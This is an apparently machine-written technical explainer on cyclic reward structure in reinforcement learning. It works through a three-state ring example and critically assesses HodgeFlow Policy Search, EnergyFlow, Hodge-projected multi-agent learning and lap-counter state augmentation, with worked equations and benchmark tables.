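Suppose we want an agent on the ring of A, B and C to keep circling in either direction and never turn back. Both laps should be optimal, and stepping back and forth between two states should be worse. The two laps together use each of the six moves once, and so do the three back-and-forth loops. If both laps have an average reward of g per step, the three loops also average g between them, so at least one of them must be at least as good as a lap. Discounting doesn't help, because if both directions are optimal, both moves are optimal in every state, and so is any combination of them, including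 stepping back and forth.

Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. The ring task is one of these because its state does not record the direction of the last move. If it did, a penalty for turning back would be enough to express the task.

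Skalse and Abate studied other kinds of tasks that scalar Markov rewards often can't express, including tasks with several objectives and tasks where risk matters. For example, suppose a machine can serve one of two customers at each step, and we judge it by how often it serves the less-served customer, so it should divide its time equally. A scalar reward can make an equal division optimal only if it is the same for both customers, and then always serving one customer is optimal too.

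## Which methods measure, remove or keep the cyclic part, and do they work?

ViStep-RL removes the cyclic part from the reward before training, while preference models with a cyclic term keep it. Other recent methods don't change the reward but impose a potential on something the learner computes during training. HodgeFlow Policy Search imposes it on the TD errors, EnergyFlow on the choice of action within a state, and Hodge-projected multi-agent learning on the updates of several agents. Of these three, only HodgeFlow Policy Search risks discarding the cyclic part of the reward.

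### HodgeFlow Policy Search

HodgeFlow Policy Search (HFPS) is the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues build on their split of the TD error. They treat the TD error δ(s,a,s') as a function on transitions and call it exact if some potential u satisfies

δ(s,a,s') = u(s') − γu(s)

on every transition the policy makes. Otherwise they subtract the closest exact function, with the policy's discounted occupancy measure as the weights, and call what remains the topological residual.

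The best u solves a Poisson equation, much like the least-squares equations for the closest gradient. At every state, take the weighted errors on incoming transitions and subtract γ times the weighted errors on outgoing ones. The result must be the same for u(s') − γu(s) as for δ. A small task has one such equation per state. For larger tasks, HFPS trains two networks, V for values and U for the potential:

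1. The agent acts and stores its transitions.
2. It draws a batch of them and computes each TD error from V.
3. It adjusts U so that U(s') − γU(s) gets closer to these errors.
4. It updates V as in ordinary TD learning, but with U(s') − γU(s) in place of the TD error.
5. If it has a separate policy network, it uses the same projected errors as advantages.

The agent can also record the average squared residual, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a warning that the data don't fit the Markov assumption.

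### Markov tasks can have a large residual

The ring of A, B and C is a Markov task with no randomness in its moves or rewards. Suppose that an agent moves to either neighbour with equal probability, that γ = 0.9, and that V is exactly right. With equal weights on the six moves, the Poisson equation at A is

3.62u(A) − 1.8[u(B) + u(C)] = −0.138,

and the solution is u(A) = −0.025 and u(B) = u(C) = 0.013.

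| Move | TD error | Projected error | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.964 |
| B to C | 1.069 | 0.001 | 1.068 |
| C to A | 0.931 | −0.037 | 0.968 |
| B to A | −1.069 | −0.037 | −1.032 |
| C to B | −0.931 | 0.001 | −0.932 |
| A to C | −1.000 | 0.036 | −1.036 |

The residual makes up 99.9% of the squared TD error. It consists almost entirely of advantages, which average to zero over the agent's moves in each state but are not zero for each individual move. If the agent instead always circles in the A–B–C direction on the same task, the TD error is zero on every move it makes, and so is the residual.

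Chance can also leave a residual, even when the agent never has a choice to make. Suppose the only action in state S leads to X or Y with equal probability, and the agent then returns to S. Reaching X gives a reward of 5 and every other move gives 0. With the exact V, the TD errors are 2.5 for reaching X, −2.5 for reaching Y and 0 for returning. If the agent starts at S and γ = 0.9, about 42% of the squared error is residual.

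Zhang and colleagues partly anticipate this. They prove that in a Markov task, the TD error of the exact V averages to zero over actions and outcomes in every state. They acknowledge that individual transitions can still have a residual because of random transitions, variable rewards or an imperfect V. The ring has none of these, and its residual comes from having more than one action, a source they omit.

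Averaging the errors over next states before fitting u doesn't fix the measure either. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, the averaged version of u(s') − γu(s) is (P − γI)u. This gives as many equations as unknowns, so unless γ is an eigenvalue of P, there is a u that matches the averaged errors exactly, whatever they are. The averaged residual is then zero even when V is badly wrong or a hidden variable affects the transitions.

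A zero residual on individual transitions doesn't show that a task is Markov. If the reward is u(s') − γu(s) and V is zero, the residual is zero however hidden memory affects the next state. A more direct test is whether the agent's earlier history helps predict the next state once its current state and action are known. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *HodgeFlow Policy Search by Topologically Dissecting Temporal-Difference Signals in Non-Markovian Environments*, still equates Markov dynamics with exact TD errors.

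### Where the discount goes

Potential shaping uses γΦ(s') − Φ(s), while HFPS uses u(s') − γu(s). The two are related by

u(s') − γu(s) = γ[γu(s') − u(s)] + (1 − γ²)u(s').

The first term on the right is a shaping term with potential γu. The second rewards arriving in states with high u, and equals 0.19u(s') at γ = 0.9. Adding a function that is exact in the HFPS sense to a reward can therefore change the best policy, whereas adding a bounded shaping term can't.

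The choice also affects what the residual measures. Changing V changes the TD error by a shaping term, which is a discounted gradient, so projecting onto shaping terms would give the same residual for every V: the cyclic part of the reward under the policy's weights. In HFPS, the residual also depends on the current V, although the effect is tiny on the ring.

Zhang and colleagues say that the sum of exact errors along a path depends only on its endpoints. When γ is below 1, this is true of neither the plain sum nor the usual discounted sum. Around a loop, for example, the plain sum is (1 − γ) times the sum of u over the states visited, instead of zero. The claim is true if each step has γ times the weight of the next step, which is the reverse of how a return weights rewards.

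### What the projection does to learning

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network U, the average squared mismatch approaches the true squared residual. They also prove that small changes in the TD errors or the discount factor cause proportionally small changes in u, although the constant of proportionality is at least 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99. The average HFPS update to V differs from the ordinary TD update by at most the size of the residual times a bound on the gradient of V. For a fixed policy and a linear V, under a stability condition, HFPS ends up no further from the ordinary TD solution than a constant times the size of the residual.

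On the ring, with exact projections and the random policy, HFPS settles at values of about 1.40, −0.70 and −0.70, slightly off the correct 1.38, −0.69 and −0.69.

The effect on the policy is much worse. The TD errors in the table favour the A–B–C direction in every state, so an ordinary policy update moves the agent towards circling. The projected errors are equal for both moves from A. From B they favour moving to C, and from C they favour moving to B, so the first policy update moves the agent towards shuttling between B and C. Shuttling earns an average of 0 per step, compared with 1 for circling. Training on the gradient part of the reward fails in the same way. The guarantees don't rule this out, because they concern the values and not the quality of the policy.

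The version of HFPS that Zhang and colleagues ran avoids most of this damage by filtering much less. They found that replacing the TD error entirely could discard too much of the learning signal, so their code mixes the projected error with the original one. The weight on the projected error shrinks as the residual grows. On the ring, that weight would be close to zero, so the method would be nearly ordinary TD learning. The code also fits U(s') − U(s) with no discount, limits the size of the TD errors, and rescales the mixture to about the size of the original error.

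It also learns action values instead of V. Once these are exact, their TD error is zero on every move of the ring, so the projection has nothing to remove, even though the reward is as cyclic as before.

### Results for HFPS

Zhang and colleagues first tested HFPS on a ring of ten states with γ = 0.99. When the reward was exactly u(s') − γu(s) for a random u, the residual fell to zero. When they added 0.1 to the reward for one move, the residual settled above zero. Both versions are Markov, so the residual can be positive even in a Markov task. In another Markov task, with 50 states and random transitions, HFPS estimated values more accurately than linear TD learning. The residual again stayed above zero, which they attribute to using only 32 features to represent the values.

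The main experiments used five simulated control tasks with a hidden memory. The agent had an extra action, "hold", that repeated its last action other than "hold", but its observations didn't show which action that was. These figures are average returns at the end of training, and higher is better. DQN is a standard method that learns action values, and DRQN adds a network with memory.

| Task | HFPS | DQN | DRQN |
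| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander | 145.6 | 10.1 | 169.1 |
| Acrobot | −82.3 | −77.2 | −500.0 |
| Pendulum | −106.2 | −593.5 | −235.8 |
| BipedalWalker | 146.0 | 52.6 | 80.6 |

HFPS learned quickly and did well overall, though it was not always the best. On BipedalWalker, its standard deviation across runs was 114. Results on the fifth task, PointMass, are hard to interpret because the final scores and standard deviations for HFPS and Dueling DQN match those for the version without hidden memory, so one set may be a mistake.

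These gains are weak evidence for the theory. An agent that never chooses "hold" faces the original Markov task, so it can avoid the hidden memory. HFPS also had an advantage when nothing was hidden. On LunarLander, its area under the learning curve was 33.7% above that of the best method without memory when observations were normal, 33.9% when they were noisy and 34.1% when they partly repeated earlier ones. If the advantage came from filtering out non-Markov effects, it should have grown as the observations got worse. The comparisons also don't include a version with the same limits and rescaling but no projection, so the limits and rescaling could explain the gains.

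### EnergyFlow: a potential over actions

EnergyFlow, the method in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies*, trains robots from expert demonstrations. An ordinary diffusion policy's network outputs a direction in which to change a noisy action. EnergyFlow's network instead outputs a number, the energy E(s,a), and the policy changes the action in the direction that lowers E fastest.

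To train the energy network, one adds noise to an expert's action and adjusts the network so that the downhill direction of the energy points back towards the original action. If the expert chooses actions with probability proportional to e^(Q(s,a)/α), where α sets how random the choices are, then the energy is −Q(s,a)/α plus an unknown number c(s) for each state. The energies therefore rank the actions within a state but don't show whether one state is better than another.

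This constraint removes rotation among the actions available in one state. The correct directions have no such rotation, because they are the gradient of an action's log-probability. In principle, the constraint therefore removes only fitting errors, and it does not affect loops through states. For example, an agent at position x that should circle the origin anticlockwise could have the energy ½|a − Jx|², where a is its velocity and J is a quarter turn. For each x, this energy is a bowl with its lowest point at a = Jx, so an agent that always chooses the lowest-energy action circles forever.

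The energy can also serve as a reward for further training, but c(s) could then change the best policy. EnergyFlow therefore subtracts the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state. We can do the equivalent with the ring's optimal action values at γ = 0.9 by subtracting the average over the two moves in each state. The moves in the A–B–C direction then get rewards of 1.03, 1.04 and 0.93, and the reverse moves get the negatives of these, so the result is close to the ring's cyclic part. But subtracting the average isn't guaranteed to preserve the best policy, because it gives larger rewards in states where the choice of action matters more.

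| Benchmark | EnergyFlow | Diffusion Policy | Flow Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoboMimic, five tasks | 93.8% | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| Meta-World, five tasks | 92.5% | 90.7% | 89.5% |

EnergyFlow's gain over Diffusion Policy was largest on ToolHang, the hardest RoboMimic task, where its success rate was 84.2% against 77.2%. It also did better when the starting positions moved further from those in the demonstrations. As a reward for reinforcement learning, the centred energy came close to a hand-designed dense reward on two tasks, while the raw energy stopped helping early. Adding the sparse reward for completing the task worked best. A physical robot succeeded in every trial on two tasks after 20 demonstrations, but this test included no other method for comparison.

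In theory, the upper bound on error grows with the number of action dimensions for unconstrained directions but not for constrained ones. A lower bound on the possible error would be stronger evidence, and the rival policies also add and remove noise differently from EnergyFlow. So the results support the whole method more than they support the constraint.

### Projecting the updates of several agents

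When several agents learn together, each one's update changes what is best for the others. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, one player's shift towards rock gives the other a reason to shift towards paper, and the two can keep cycling indefinitely. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (Zhang, Imani and colleagues, 2026) proposes Hodge-projected multi-agent learning (HPML) to stop this. HPML stacks the agents' updates into one vector at each joint policy and replaces the resulting vector field with the closest gradient field.

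One version builds a graph from a sample of recent joint policies, connecting each to its nearest neighbours. The value on each edge is the dot product of the average update at its two ends and the displacement between them. Least squares then fits a potential to these values, as it does for a reward on a state graph, and the agents move in the direction that increases the potential. A second version trains a neural network as the potential.

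HPML deals with loops through policies rather than states, so it doesn't remove the cyclic part of the reward. For example, suppose a single agent on the ring moves in the A–B–C direction with probability p. Its gain is 2p − 1, a function of p with slope 2, so the update is already a gradient. The projection doesn't change it, and the agent learns to circle the ring.

With several agents, the projection can make the updates settle at a point that is not an equilibrium. For example, one player might choose x and get −x²/2 − xy, while another chooses y and gets −y²/2 + xy − y. If each follows the slope of its own payoff, x changes at the rate −x − y and y at the rate x − y − 1, and the players spiral in to the equilibrium at (½, −½). Projecting these updates using samples spread evenly around (0, 0) removes the rotation (−y, x) and leaves (−x, −y − 1). The players then settle at (0, −1), where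 the first player could still gain by raising x.

The outcome depends on the sampling distribution. If the samples were instead spread evenly around the players' current choices, the projected update at that point would equal the original one. Zhang and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation. Their bound on the distance from equilibrium also has a term that is proportional to the removed part and doesn't shrink with more training.

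HPML reduced cycling as intended in small games with a known rotation. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on ten scenarios from Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games about coordination and social dilemmas. They added it to MAPPO, a standard multi-agent method, and trained five runs per scenario.

| Method | Average normalised return |
| --- | --- |
| HPML, graph version | 98.7 |
| HPML, neural version | 98.2 |
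| HAPPO | 79.4 |
| MAPPO | 78.1 |

The comparison with MAPPO is fairly direct because both methods used the same networks and amount of experience. Some individual results are uncertain. On Clean Up, for example, the graph version scored 100.0 with a standard error of 25.9, while MAPPO scored 86.2. It is also unclear whether removing rotation explains the gain, because the graph and neural versions had almost equal returns even though their remaining cyclic energy, on the paper's measure, averaged 0.074 and 411 respectively.

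### Unrolling the ring with a lap counter

A designer who wants a potential to represent the whole reward can enlarge the state. On the ring, the designer can add a counter n that goes up by 1 when the agent moves from C to A and down by 1 when it moves from A to C. The potential is 3n plus a height of 0 at A, 3 at B and 4 at C. The change in potential on each move equals the reward exactly.

| Laps (n) | A | B | C |
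| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

For example, moving from C on lap 0 to A on lap 1 gives 3 − 4 = −1, which is the reward for that step. The counter turns the ring into an infinite line, where the only loops left are ones where the agent retraces its steps, and their rewards sum to zero. Adding 1 for each step forward to the least-squares potential (0, 2, 2) gives the same heights, so the cyclic part becomes a constant slope along the line.

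The potential now has no upper or lower limit, so the shaping theorem doesn't apply and the agent still has a reason to circle. The state space is also larger, because an agent that starts at A can reach 201 positions on the line within 100 steps, instead of three states. If it keeps circling, it never returns to a position it has visited, so a learner that stores a separate estimate for each position can't use what it learned on earlier laps.

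A lap counter isn't enough if each step has a reward of −1, because stepping out and back gives a total of −2 without changing the position or the lap count. The state then also needs a clock. A simpler general solution is to include the total reward so far in the state and use it as the potential. This works for any reward, but the potential only records what the agent has received. With discounting, the lap counter alone doesn't give the ring a potential. The state has to include the time t and the discounted total so far, and the potential is that total divided by γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, this multiplies the total by about 194 after 50 steps.

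The potential doesn't make the value function more useful either. Future rewards don't depend on how many laps the agent has completed, so V for the circling policy is 11.40 at A on every lap. An agent that acts on V alone still moves back and forth between A and B. Climbing the new potential one step at a time doesn't work any better, because both neighbours of C are lower than C. The agent would have to look two steps ahead to see that continuing to B on the next lap leads higher.

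Action values can be learned without unrolling the ring. The six values are the same on every lap, so the agent stores only those six and improves them each time it goes around the ring. Average-reward methods also store little: one relative value per state and a single gain, which is the slope of the unrolled line.

Enlarging the state is more useful when the agent lacks information it needs to predict what happens next. In the HFPS control tasks, adding the last action other than "hold" to the observation would make the task Markov again. If there is a limit on consecutive holds, the observation would also need a count of them. This takes only one or two extra variables, but it wouldn't generally give the reward a potential. The ring, by contrast, is already Markov, and the lap counter gives its reward a potential without changing the best policy.
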